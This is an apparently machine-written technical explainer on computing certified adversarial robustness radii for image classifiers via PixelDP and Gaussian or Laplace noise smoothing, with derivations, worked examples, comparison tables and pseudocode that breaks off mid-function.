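# Certified attack size for a single prediction: how it is computed from the noise scale and the score margin

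## What does it mean to certify an attack size for one prediction?

The certified attack size of a machine-learning classifier's prediction is a number such that any smaller change to the input provably leaves the predicted label unchanged. If an image classifier labels two photographs "stop sign", with certified sizes of 0.5 and 0.1, the first prediction has the stronger guarantee. The method described here works for large neural networks of almost any design. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, averages each label's scores across the copies, and computes the certified size from the amount of noise and the two highest averages.

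### Scores, perturbations and norms

The classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and computes a score for each possible label. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. Ordinary training does little to keep these scores steady when the input changes slightly, so an attacker can often find a small change v, called a perturbation, such that x + v looks the same to a person but gets a different label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic example of a small sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a yield sign.

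"Small" needs a measure, and the field mostly uses three. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the single largest change. Take an image of only three pixels, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, and let v = (0.3, −0.4, 0). Then:

- ℓ1: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7
- ℓ2: √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.5
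- ℓ∞: 0.4

The same perturbation can have different sizes under different norms, so a certified size means little without its norm. Unless the text says otherwise, sizes here are measured in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) converts ℓ2 attack sizes into the more familiar pixel units of 0 to 255. An ℓ2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, from black to white, or to change ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 each or a thousand by 8 each. The same size of attack spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image would change each value by about two thirds of one brightness step.

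### The true distance and a proved lower bound

A prediction at x is robust to attacks of size L if the classifier gives x + v the same label as x for every perturbation v with norm at most L. This means the label with the highest score at x must also have the highest score at every such x + v. Robustness is difficult to certify because there are infinitely many perturbations to rule out.

The true distance at x is the size of the smallest perturbation that really changes the label:

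r(x) = inf { ‖v‖ : the label at x + v differs from the label at x }

The infimum, "inf", is the minimum size, or the value that the sizes approach if no perturbation attains it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this quantity the "local robust radius", and Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion. A certified attack size R(x) is a number that comes with a proof that R(x) ≤ r(x).

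Suppose the true distance at some image is 1.3. Certified sizes of 0.9 and 0.2 are then both valid, but 0.9 is more useful. A certified size of zero is always valid but useless. A certified size of 0.2 does not imply that an attack of size 0.3 would succeed, only that the proof does not cover attacks larger than 0.2. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true distance. If somebody finds a perturbation of size 1.6 that changes the label, the true distance is at most 1.6. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) points out that attacks can supply only such upper bounds.

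*CLEVER*, a robustness score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates the true distance instead of certifying an attack size. It scales to large networks, and Weng and colleagues found it close to the true distance where they could check. But the estimate may be too high, so it doesn't guarantee that smaller attacks will fail.

### Why not compute the true distance?

Hein and Andriushchenko formulate the search for the smallest label-changing perturbation as a minimisation problem. They note that the problem is typically non-convex, so a search that runs downhill can get stuck far from the best answer. In the common ReLU network, the difficulty comes from the units, each of which outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. If one knew which units were on, the network would be a linear function and the nearest label change would be easy to find,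 but n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known algorithm's running time grows explosively in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm can avoid this. Weng and colleagues showed that even a rough answer is hard to compute for ℓ1 perturbations. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

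Worst-case theorems still allow for programs that work well in practice, and these have improved a lot since 2017, when an exact check of one input on a network with 300 hidden neurons could take a few hours. The best recent evidence comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports a run of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on six image classifiers. Of 60,000 checks, each allowed up to 1,000 seconds, 2,994 timed out. On the worst of the six networks, 14.33% did. The conditions were favourable, since the images were small and researchers had trained the networks specifically so that certification would succeed. Each check also tested only one preset attack size, whereas closing in on the true distance takes a series of checks, with the interval halved each time.

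The competition does include a network with 138 million parameters, but it has only 18 checks for that network, and some of them let a single pixel vary. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes scaling beyond a few million neurons as a remaining challenge. We should therefore not expect to learn the true distance at an arbitrary input for a large network.

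### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A failed attack on the classifier is no substitute for a certificate, however strong the attack. The usual attack follows the gradient. It works out which small change to each pixel would lower the leading label's score most, takes a step in that direction and repeats. A defence can stall this procedure by making the gradient useless, for instance by inserting a step that has no derivative, without removing any of the harmful perturbations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes this point about masked gradients.

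This has happened often. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen more published defences, even though the designers had already tried attacks tailored to their own defence.

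The verification competition now tests for this failure. Its SoundnessBench benchmark contains networks with planted counterexamples that standard gradient attacks struggle to find, so a tool that treats a failed search as proof will give wrong answers. Repeated failure by strong and inventive attackers is still some evidence that a classifier is robust, but no number of failed attacks proves it. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none can.

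### Averaging over noise

To avoid these problems, we replace the ordinary model, called the base classifier, with a smoothed classifier that is easier to reason about. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the base classifier on every copy, and averages the scores for each label. It then returns the label with the highest average score. Cohen and colleagues use a version in which each noisy copy casts one vote for its top label. That label scores 1 and the others score 0, so a label's average score is the fraction of copies that received it.

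Three symbols describe the outcome at an input x:

- p_A, the top score, is the highest average score over the noise.
- p_B, the runner-up score, is the second-highest.
- σ, the noise scale, is the standard deviation of the Gaussian (bell-curve) noise on each pixel value.

Averaging helps because the noisy copies of nearby inputs overlap. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and those of x + v form a cloud of the same shape around x + v. When v is short compared with σ, the two clouds overlap almost entirely. The base classifier's scores may vary sharply from one point to the next, but their average over one cloud cannot differ much from their average over the other. So if p_A is far enough above p_B at x, the same label must still have the highest average score at x + v.

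This argument doesn't depend on the internals of the base classifier, so the same proof works for a network of any size, though a bigger network makes the calculation slower. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may be as fragile as before. From here on, "true distance" refers to the smoothed classifier's true distance.

The noise is far larger than the attacks it guards against. With σ = 0.5, a typical pixel value moves by about half the range from black to white. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the noise has an ℓ2 length of roughly 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194. The certified sizes that Cohen and colleagues tabulate for such images run from 0.5 to 3. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the large random changes as drowning out the small adversarial ones.

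### Turning scores into standard deviations

For Gaussian noise, we also need Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84, because 80% of the area under the bell curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. Similarly, Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, because 10% lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations under the mean, and Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, because half lies below the mean itself.

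The conversion stretches the scale near its ends, so a gain of ten percentage points counts for much more when the score is already high. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.60 moves it about 0.25 standard deviations, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 moves it about 1.10.

We use one image as the worked example throughout. The classifier chooses among ten labels, and the noise scale is σ = 0.5. The average scores are p_A = 0.8 for the leading label, p_B = 0.1 for the runner-up, and 0.1 in total for the other eight. The score margin is how far p_A lies above p_B, and it can be expressed as a difference (0.7), a ratio (8), or a gap between normal quantiles (0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12). Different formulas use different forms and certify different sizes. For now we assume we know both scores exactly, although in practice we have to estimate them from a finite number of noisy copies.

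### Where the idea came from

Certified sizes for individual inputs are slightly older than the noise method. Hein and Andriushchenko presented theirs in 2017 as the first formal guarantees specific to an instance. Their bound divides the gap between two scores by the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink near the input. They derived it for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and warned that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. In 2018 Weng and colleagues introduced a method for ReLU networks that could compute bounds within tens of seconds for networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons. On small networks where they could compute the true distance to the nearest successful attack, their bounds were two to three times smaller than that distance.

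PixelDP, published by Lecuyer and colleagues the same year, removed that dependence by adding noise to the input or to an early layer. Others had already tried noise as a defence, but without proving any guarantee. PixelDP's proof came from differential privacy, a theory that bounds how much a noisy computation can reveal about any one record in a database. PixelDP treats pixels as the records. It was the first certified defence at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each prediction, PixelDP could also return a "robustness size certificate", written L_max, the largest attack size at which its robustness condition still holds.

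In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved a larger certified size for the same Gaussian noise. Because their analysis didn't use differential privacy, they called the technique randomized smoothing instead of PixelDP. Newer work such as *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict the averaged scores, still uses the 2019 name and starts from the 2019 formula.

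## How does noise turn a score margin into a guarantee for one attack size?

For an attack size L fixed in advance, PixelDP checks whether the smoothed classifier keeps its label at x under every perturbation v with ‖v‖ ≤ L. The check is an inequality between the two highest average scores. Its proof uses differential privacy to limit how much the noisy outputs can change when the input moves by up to L.

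### Pixels in the place of database rows

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe it as a data holder's promise to each person in a database that allowing their data to be used will not affect them. Their example is a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they would have risen whether or not he took part, so the study has not violated his privacy. To keep the promise, the data holder randomises the published answers so that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the distribution of those answers.

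Formally, a randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + δ

The inequality holds in both directions because the neighbour relation is symmetric. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, an outcome that has probability 0.10 at one input can have probability at most 1.65 × 0.10 + 0.01 ≈ 0.175 at a neighbouring input. Smaller values of ε and δ require the two distributions to be closer.

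In a database, two tables are neighbours if they differ in one row. Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image's pixels as the rows. Changing one row would then mean changing one pixel by any amount, but the definition also works with other distances, including the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. They count two images as neighbours if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ L. The algorithm A is one noisy run of the network, which returns a score for each label.

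Differential privacy in machine learning usually means adding noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any training example. PixelDP instead uses noise to protect a prediction against changes to the input, which does not protect the privacy of the people whose data trained the model. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) points this out and proposes a system meant to provide both protections. Private training alone does not replace PixelDP, because a privately trained model may still change its answer when a few pixels change.

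PixelDP does not keep the input image secret. Under the composition rule in the University of Washington's *Basics of differential privacy* (2025), the ε values of repeated runs add up, so a few hundred noisy runs on the same image would leave very little privacy. This does not affect the proof, which requires only that a single run satisfy the definition of differential privacy. The extra runs are used only to estimate the average score.

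### From probabilities to average scores

The definition limits probabilities, whereas the smoothed classifier compares averages. Lecuyer and colleagues connect the two with a short lemma. Let A(x) now stand for one label's noisy score, a random number between 0 and 1, and let E[A(x)] be its average over the noise. If the noisy scores are (ε, δ)-differentially private for changes of size up to L, then for every v with ‖v‖ ≤ L,

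E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x + v)] + δ

The proof takes three steps:

1. Rewrite the average as an integral over thresholds: E[A(x)] = ∫₀¹ P(A(x) > t) dt. To see why this works, note that a score of 0.7 exceeds every threshold between 0 and 0.7, a stretch of length 0.7. Averaging over the noise turns "exceeds t" into a probability.
2. Apply the definition at each threshold. The scores above t form a set of outputs, so P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x + v) > t) + δ.
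3. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The first term on the right becomes e^ε · E[A(x + v)]. The second is a constant δ over an interval of length 1, which gives δ.

The last term depends on the range of the scores. If they ran from 0 to 10, it would be 10δ. The lemma does not hold for negative scores. For example, a score that always equals −1 is perfectly private, even with δ = 0, but −1 ≤ −e^ε is false for any positive ε. An earlier version of the PixelDP paper contained this mistake, and Lecuyer and colleagues later published a corrected lemma for negative outputs. Their classification results were unaffected because those scores lie between 0 and 1. A network's raw outputs may be any real numbers, so we have to convert them to probabilities or votes before applying the lemma.

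### The condition on the two top scores

Take any perturbation v of size at most L. Write p_A′ for the leading label's average score at x + v, and p_i′ for the average score of some other label i at the same point. The attack fails if p_A′ stays above every p_i′. We can apply the lemma once in each direction:

- **The leader's fall.** Going from x to x + v, the lemma gives p_A ≤ e^ε · p_A′ + δ. Rearranged, p_A′ ≥ (p_A − δ) / e^ε.
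- **A rival's rise.** With x and x + v swapped, the lemma gives p_i′ ≤ e^ε · p_i + δ. No rival starts above p_B, so p_i′ ≤ e^ε · p_B + δ.

The label is therefore safe if the leader's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of any rival:

(p_A − δ) / e^ε > e^ε · p_B + δ

Multiplying through by e^ε and moving δ to the right gives PixelDP's robustness condition:

p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ

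The factor e^(2ε) is the product of one e^ε for the leader's fall and another for the rival's rise. Each bound also contributes a δ term, and the rival's is multiplied by e^ε when we clear the fraction. The condition depends only on the noise and the scores at x, so a single comparison can rule out infinitely many attacks without examining any perturbed image.

If δ = 0, the condition reduces to p_A / p_B > e^(2ε), so what counts is the ratio form of the score margin.

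### Why δ costs margin but adds no chance of failure

People who work on differential privacy often think of δ as the probability that the guarantee fails, and Phan and colleagues call it a "broken probability". This is a real worry for a person in a database, because one unlucky output could expose them permanently.

The smoothed classifier's prediction, however, depends on scores averaged over the noise, not on a single output. If the attacker's change pushes a rival's score from 0 to 1 for noise draws with a total probability of 0.01, the rival's average rises by 0.01. Those draws can't raise it further, because no score exceeds 1. The robustness condition already allows for this increase, so a positive δ makes the test harder to pass but adds no risk that the guarantee fails. If we knew the average scores exactly, the guarantee would hold with certainty. The only chance of failure, written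 α, comes from having to estimate them.

### How much noise is enough?

Let g(x) be whatever the network computes before the noise enters. The sensitivity Δ is the most that g can change per unit of input change:

Δ = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

An attack of size L can then shift g(x) by at most ΔL, so the noise has to be wide enough to mask a shift of that size. In the definition of Δ, the denominator uses the same norm as the attack, and the numerator uses the ℓ1 norm for Laplace noise and the ℓ2 norm for Gaussian noise.

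**Laplace noise** has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), with a sharp peak at zero. PixelDP sets its scale to

b = ΔL / ε

which is a standard deviation of √2 · ΔL/ε. The proof is short. Shifting one coordinate by s changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(|s|/b). The factors for the separate coordinates multiply, so their exponents add up to at most the ℓ1 size of the whole shift divided by b. That is at most ΔL/b = ε. Since the density never changes by more than e^ε anywhere, no set of outputs can change in probability by more than e^ε, and δ is 0.

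**Gaussian noise** needs a standard deviation of

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL / ε, for ε ≤ 1

Here δ has to be positive because the tails of the bell curve thin out so quickly that, far enough out in the direction of the shift, the ratio of the two densities exceeds any fixed bound. δ accounts for the small probability of noise landing that far out.

The standard proof of the rule above covers only ε ≤ 1. In *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Balle and Wang (2018) proved that for large ε the noise must be at least ΔL/√(2ε). The noise given by the rule shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/ε, so it eventually becomes too small. For δ = 0.05, it is certainly too small once ε passes about 13.

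Balle and Wang also found the exact requirement. Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

Φ(ΔL/2σ − εσ/ΔL) − e^ε · Φ(−ΔL/2σ − εσ/ΔL) ≤ δ

PixelDP uses the simpler rule, which is valid within its range but asks for more noise than necessary.

When building a network, Lecuyer and colleagues choose ε, δ and a "construction attack bound", which they use as L in the noise rule. Most of their experiments use ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. With these values and Δ = 1, a construction attack bound of 0.1 gives σ ≈ 0.25. σ then stays fixed, and we can test a prediction against other attack sizes by calculating the ε for each one.

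### Where to put the noise

The simplest place to add noise is the image itself. Then g leaves the image unchanged, and Δ = 1 when the same norm measures the attack and the shift.

The noise can also go after the first layer, which in most image networks is linear and multiplies the input by a matrix W. For ℓ2 attacks and Gaussian noise, Δ is the largest singular value of W, meaning the most W can stretch any input. A layer that doubles every value has Δ = 2 and needs twice the noise for the same guarantee. If training enlarges the weights while the noise stays fixed, the noise becomes too small for the guarantee to hold. PixelDP therefore adjusts the first layer's weights throughout training to keep Δ at or below 1.

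The noise can in principle be added deeper in the network, because multiplying the sensitivities of successive layers gives a valid bound on their combined sensitivity. But the bound gets looser with every layer, and some common layers, such as batch normalisation, don't seem to fit this analysis. Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early.

PixelDP reached ImageNet scale with its most practical option, which adds the noise inside an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its own input. The noise goes in after the autoencoder's first layer, and the whole autoencoder sits in front of Inception-v3, an existing ImageNet classifier. The classifier was then fine-tuned for 20,000 steps instead of being trained again from scratch.

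All these designs rely on post-processing, the fact that no later computation can undo a differential privacy guarantee. Let z be the noisy value and h the rest of the network. The output h(z) is in a set S exactly when z is in the set of values that h maps into S. The privacy inequality holds for every set of z values, including that one, so it also holds for h(z) with the same ε and δ. This argument requires that h has no other access to the original image, so a skip connection that carries clean pixels around the noise would void the guarantee.

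Post-processing preserves the inequality, but the network still has to produce a score margin. Lecuyer and colleagues note that one could in theory train it without noise and add noise only at prediction time. The proof would still hold, but in their experience almost no predictions were both correct and certified.

A classifier can use the image twice and still have a guarantee if each use has its own noise. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) uses a first noisy copy to identify which parts of the image matter, masks out the rest, and classifies with the help of a second noisy copy. For Gaussian noise, two copies with scales σ₁ and σ₂ give the same protection as one with scale σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². Two copies at about 0.71 each are therefore equivalent to one at 0.5. On the paper's benchmarks for attacks measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the method raised ordinary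 accuracy by 1 to 15 percentage points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends this calculation to a diffusion model that cleans up the noisy image over many steps while adding fresh noise.

### Checking one image at L = 0.1

In the running example, p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. Put the noise in the image, so that Δ = 1, and ask whether the prediction is robust to ℓ2 attacks of size 0.1. Since the noise is already fixed, we turn the Gaussian rule around to find ε:

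ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL / σ

With δ = 0.01, the square root is 3.11, so ε = 3.11 × 0.1 / 0.5 ≈ 0.62. The right-hand side of the robustness condition is then

e^(1.24) × 0.1 + (1 + e^(0.62)) × 0.01 ≈ 0.347 + 0.029 ≈ 0.375

The top score of 0.8 is above 0.375, so no perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 or less can change this label.

The choice of δ = 0.01 was ours. The same noise satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ, and the prediction is certified if any one of them passes:

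| δ | ε | e^(2ε) · p_B | (1 + e^ε) · δ | p_A must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.409 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.347 | 0.029 | 0.375 |
| 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.453 | 0.003 | 0.456 |

Lowering δ shrinks the second term but raises ε, which increases the first, so the best δ is an intermediate value. The requirement is also higher than necessary because the noise rule is loose. Under Balle and Wang's exact formula, the noise in the first row achieves ε = 0.51 with a δ of only about 0.0005, which would lower the requirement from 0.409 to 0.277.

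Now take another image, with p_A = 0.5 and p_B = 0.2. At δ = 0.01, its top score would have to exceed 0.722. It also fails the condition at the other two values of δ, so the condition can't rule out an attack of size 0.1.

### Doubling the attack size

With the noise and δ fixed, ε is proportional to L. This also holds for Laplace noise, where ε = ΔL/b. The equivalent property for databases is called group privacy. When δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one changed row becomes kε for k changed rows. Zhao includes this scaling in the definition by multiplying ε by the distance between the two inputs.

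Doubling L doubles ε, which squares the factor e^(2ε) in front of p_B, so the robustness condition tightens faster than L grows. In the running example with δ = 0.01, increasing L from 0.05 to 0.1 raises ε from 0.31 to 0.62 and the factor from 1.86 to 3.47. At L = 0.2, ε would be 1.24, which is outside the range of the Gaussian rule, so the largest L that passes for this δ is between 0.1 and 0.2.

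## How is the largest certified size computed for one input?

To find the largest certified size for an input, we hold the noise fixed and treat the attack size L as the unknown. Lecuyer and colleagues define L_max as the largest L at which the robustness condition still holds:

p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ

The certification condition depends on L through ε, which is proportional to L when the noise scale and δ are fixed. Each input has its own L_max because p_A and p_B vary between inputs, even though the noise scale is the same for all of them.

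### Why there is a largest size

With δ fixed, both terms on the right-hand side grow as L increases, while p_A does not change. (One sentence in the PixelDP paper incorrectly states that doubling the attack size halves ε. The formula next to it correctly doubles ε.) So if the condition holds at some L, it also holds at every smaller L. The sizes that satisfy the condition form an interval starting at zero, and L_max is its upper end.

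The interval has nonzero length whenever p_A is above p_B, because for a small enough L we can choose ε and δ as close to zero as we like, which brings the right-hand side down towards p_B.

L_max is strictly a supremum, not a maximum, because the condition requires p_A to be greater than the right-hand side, and the two are equal at L_max. The guarantee therefore covers every perturbation smaller than L_max, and code that reports L_max should round it down.

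### Laplace noise: a closed formula

With Laplace noise of scale b, δ is 0 and ε = ΔL/b. The condition becomes

p_A > e^(2ΔL/b) · p_B

Dividing by p_B, taking logarithms and solving for L gives

L_max = (b / 2Δ) · ln(p_A / p_B)

The two scores affect the certified size only through their ratio. In the running example the ratio is 8, and ln 8 ≈ 2.08, so with noise in the image (Δ = 1) L_max ≈ 1.04b. This is an ℓ1 size, since Laplace noise in the image has Δ = 1 only for ℓ1 attacks. An input with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.005 has a ratio of 198 and L_max ≈ 2.64b. The size has no upper limit, but each additional b requires the ratio to be e² ≈ 7.4 times larger.

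The PixelDP paper uses σ for two different quantities, so it is easy to put the wrong one into the formula for L_max. Where the paper introduces the noise, σ is the standard deviation, which for Laplace noise is √2 · ΔL/ε. Where it defines L_max, σ = ΔL/ε, which is the scale b. If we add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, its scale is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354, and the largest certified size in the running example is 1.04 × 0.354 ≈ 0.37. Using the standard deviation instead would give 0.52, which is 41% more than the proof supports.

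### Gaussian noise: choosing ε and δ

With Gaussian noise, the largest attack size we can certify depends on which pair of ε and δ we use. In the running example, it is 0.161 with δ = 0.01 and 0.132 with δ = 0.001. We want the pair that gives the largest size.

Cohen and colleagues reduce this to a search over one number, in an appendix that restates PixelDP's guarantee to compare it with their own. They write β for ε and γ for δ, and add the noise to the image. The derivation below keeps the symbols used so far and allows any Δ.

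1. Start from the Gaussian noise rule, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL/ε, and solve it for δ:

   δ = 1.25 · exp(−σ²ε² / 2Δ²L²)

2. Put this into the robustness condition, which now has only ε and L as unknowns:

   p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + 1.25 · (1 + e^ε) · exp(−σ²ε² / 2Δ²L²)

3. Move the p_B term to the left and divide:

   (p_A − e^(2ε) · p_B) / (1.25 · (1 + e^ε)) > exp(−σ²ε² / 2Δ²L²)

   The right-hand side is always positive, so the left-hand side has to be positive too. That requires ε < ½ ln(p_A/p_B).

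4. Take logarithms and solve for L:

   L < σε / (Δ · √(2 ln(1.25 · (1 + e^ε) / (p_A − e^(2ε) · p_B))))

Call the right-hand side of the last line L(ε). Every permitted ε gives a valid certified size, and L_max is the largest of them:

L_max = the supremum of L(ε) over 0 < ε ≤ min(1, ½ ln(p_A/p_B))

The limit of 1 comes from the noise rule. The other limit, ½ ln(p_A/p_B), is the Laplace answer in units of b/Δ.

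Raising ε increases the numerator σε but leaves room only for a smaller δ, the same trade-off as before.

### Two inputs, worked through

The table gives L(ε) for the running example and for the more confident prediction with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.005. In both cases Δ = 1. The δ columns show the δ that goes with each ε.

| ε | δ, running example | L(ε), running example | δ, confident input | L(ε), confident input |
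|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.278 | 0.144σ | 0.430 | 0.171σ |
| 0.50 | 0.199 | 0.261σ | 0.369 | 0.320σ |
| 0.75 | 0.113 | 0.342σ | 0.310 | 0.449σ |
| 0.90 | 0.056 | 0.362σ | 0.277 | 0.519σ |
| 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.340σ | 0.256 | 0.562σ |

For the running example, the certified size peaks at ε ≈ 0.90. With σ = 0.5, L_max ≈ 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.18. We can check this against the condition. At L = 0.18 and ε = 0.90, the noise rule gives δ ≈ 0.055, and the right-hand side is 0.605 + 0.190 = 0.795, just under the top score of 0.8. At L = 0.182, the right-hand side is 0.808, so the prediction fails the condition.

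The certified size is within about 1% of its maximum for any ε between 0.85 and 0.95, so a coarse search over ε is enough.

For the confident input, L(ε) is still rising when ε reaches 1. The search has to stop there, so L_max ≈ 0.56σ, or 0.28 with σ = 0.5.

The image with p_A = 0.5 and p_B = 0.2 failed at L = 0.1 for all three values of δ that we tried. For this image, the same search gives a best ε of about 0.41 and an L_max of 0.14σ, or 0.07, so no δ can certify it at L = 0.1 under this noise rule.

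The certified size depends on the runner-up's score as well as the leader's. Cohen and colleagues plot L(ε) for p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2. The peak is about 0.24σ, so doubling the runner-up's score from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the certified size by a third.

### A ceiling of 0.57σ

The confident input's scores are close to perfect, but its certified size is only about one and a half times that of the running example. With Laplace noise, the ratio was two and a half. It is smaller here because ε cannot exceed 1.

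For any given ε, L(ε) increases when p_A rises or p_B falls. The best possible case is therefore p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, where the base classifier gives the same label to practically every noisy copy. Then

L(ε) = σε / (Δ · √(2 ln(1.25 · (1 + e^ε))))

This expression increases with ε up to ε = 1, where it equals 0.57σ/Δ. This is the largest size that PixelDP's Gaussian certificate can give for any input, whatever its scores.

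The construction attack bound also limits L_max, because it helps determine σ. With PixelDP's usual settings, a bound of 0.1 gives σ ≈ 0.25, so no prediction from such a network can have a certified size above about 0.145. A prediction with the running example's scores gets about 0.092, slightly below the construction bound.

At p_A = 1 the true distance should be very large, since the label hardly ever changes even when the noise moves the image much further than any attack being considered. So the ceiling is a weakness of the proof, and several authors have tried to remove it.

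### Can we drop the limit on ε?

The search can't run past ε = 1 with the same noise rule, because the rule has no proof there and, as Balle and Wang showed, it fails for large enough ε. For the confident input, searching further would give 0.89σ, at ε ≈ 2.3, but without a proof. A bigger constant in place of 1.25 would not help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that for each δ, any rule that sets the noise to Δ/ε times some function of δ fails beyond some value of ε. They also list a dozen published papers that used the classical rules at values of ε and δ where the guarantee does not hold.

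A replacement rule has to shrink more slowly as ε grows. Phan, Vu and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism*, proved one that holds for every positive ε, as long as δ is below about 0.48:

σ ≥ ΔL · (√s + √(s + ε)) / (√2 · ε), where s = ln(√(2/π) / δ)

As before, for each ε we take the δ that the scores allow and solve for L. L stays at 0.36σ for the running example, because its best ε was already below 1, where the new rule needs nearly the same noise as the old one. For the confident input, L rises from 0.56σ to 0.82σ, again at ε ≈ 2.3. L also no longer has a ceiling, so it can keep growing as the scores approach 1 and 0.

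The formula that Phan and colleagues print for the maximum size divides by ε once more than their theorem does, which multiplies each size by ε. The error is harmless when ε is below 1, because it makes the sizes too small. Above 1, it makes them larger than the theorem supports, and the confident input would get about 2σ instead of 0.82σ. Implementing the method from the theorem avoids this error.

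This matters for their experiments too, which measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given attack size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they report an average improvement of 8.63% over PixelDP for ℓ∞ attacks, with ε set to 8. If the experiments used the printed formula, some of that gain is not real. Some of it may also come from the other half of their method, which spreads the noise unevenly, putting more on the features that most affect the network's error.

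Balle and Wang's exact formula removes the limit without adding an approximation. For any ε, it gives the smallest δ that Gaussian noise achieves, and we can put that δ into PixelDP's condition. The formula can't be solved for L in closed form, so we have to search for L numerically. The largest certified size is then 0.92σ for the running example and 1.34σ for the confident input.

Balle and Wang also proved a much simpler result, for ε = 0, that can be solved by hand. Gaussian noise with standard deviation ΔL/(2δ) satisfies the privacy definition with ε = 0. The robustness condition then reduces to p_A > p_B + 2δ, and substituting δ = ΔL/(2σ) gives

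L < (σ/Δ) · (p_A − p_B)

So the difference between the two scores, multiplied by the noise scale, is itself a certified size.

| Noise rule | Running example | Confident input |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, ε ≤ 1 (PixelDP) | 0.36σ | 0.56σ |
| Phan and colleagues, any ε | 0.36σ | 0.82σ |
| Balle and Wang, ε = 0 | 0.70σ | 0.985σ |
| Balle and Wang, exact, any ε | 0.92σ | 1.34σ |

Even the one-line formula certifies much larger sizes than PixelDP's optimised search on both inputs. It certifies the image with scores 0.5 and 0.2 up to 0.15, so this image passes at L = 0.1 after all. Much of PixelDP's shortfall therefore comes from the classical noise rule and not from differential privacy, although Cohen and colleagues obtained still larger sizes without differential privacy.

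### The procedure

The program below computes PixelDP's L_max from the two scores, the noise and the sensitivity. For Laplace noise it uses the closed formula. For Gaussian noise it tries a thousand values of ε and keeps the best.

```
function L_max(p_A, p_B, noise, Δ):
    if p_A ≤ p_B: return 0

    if noise is Laplace with scale b:
        if p_B = 0: return infinity
        return (b / (2Δ)) · ln(p_A / p_B)

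    if noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ:
        top = 1
        if p_B > 0: top = min(1, ½ · ln(p_A / p_B))
        best = 0
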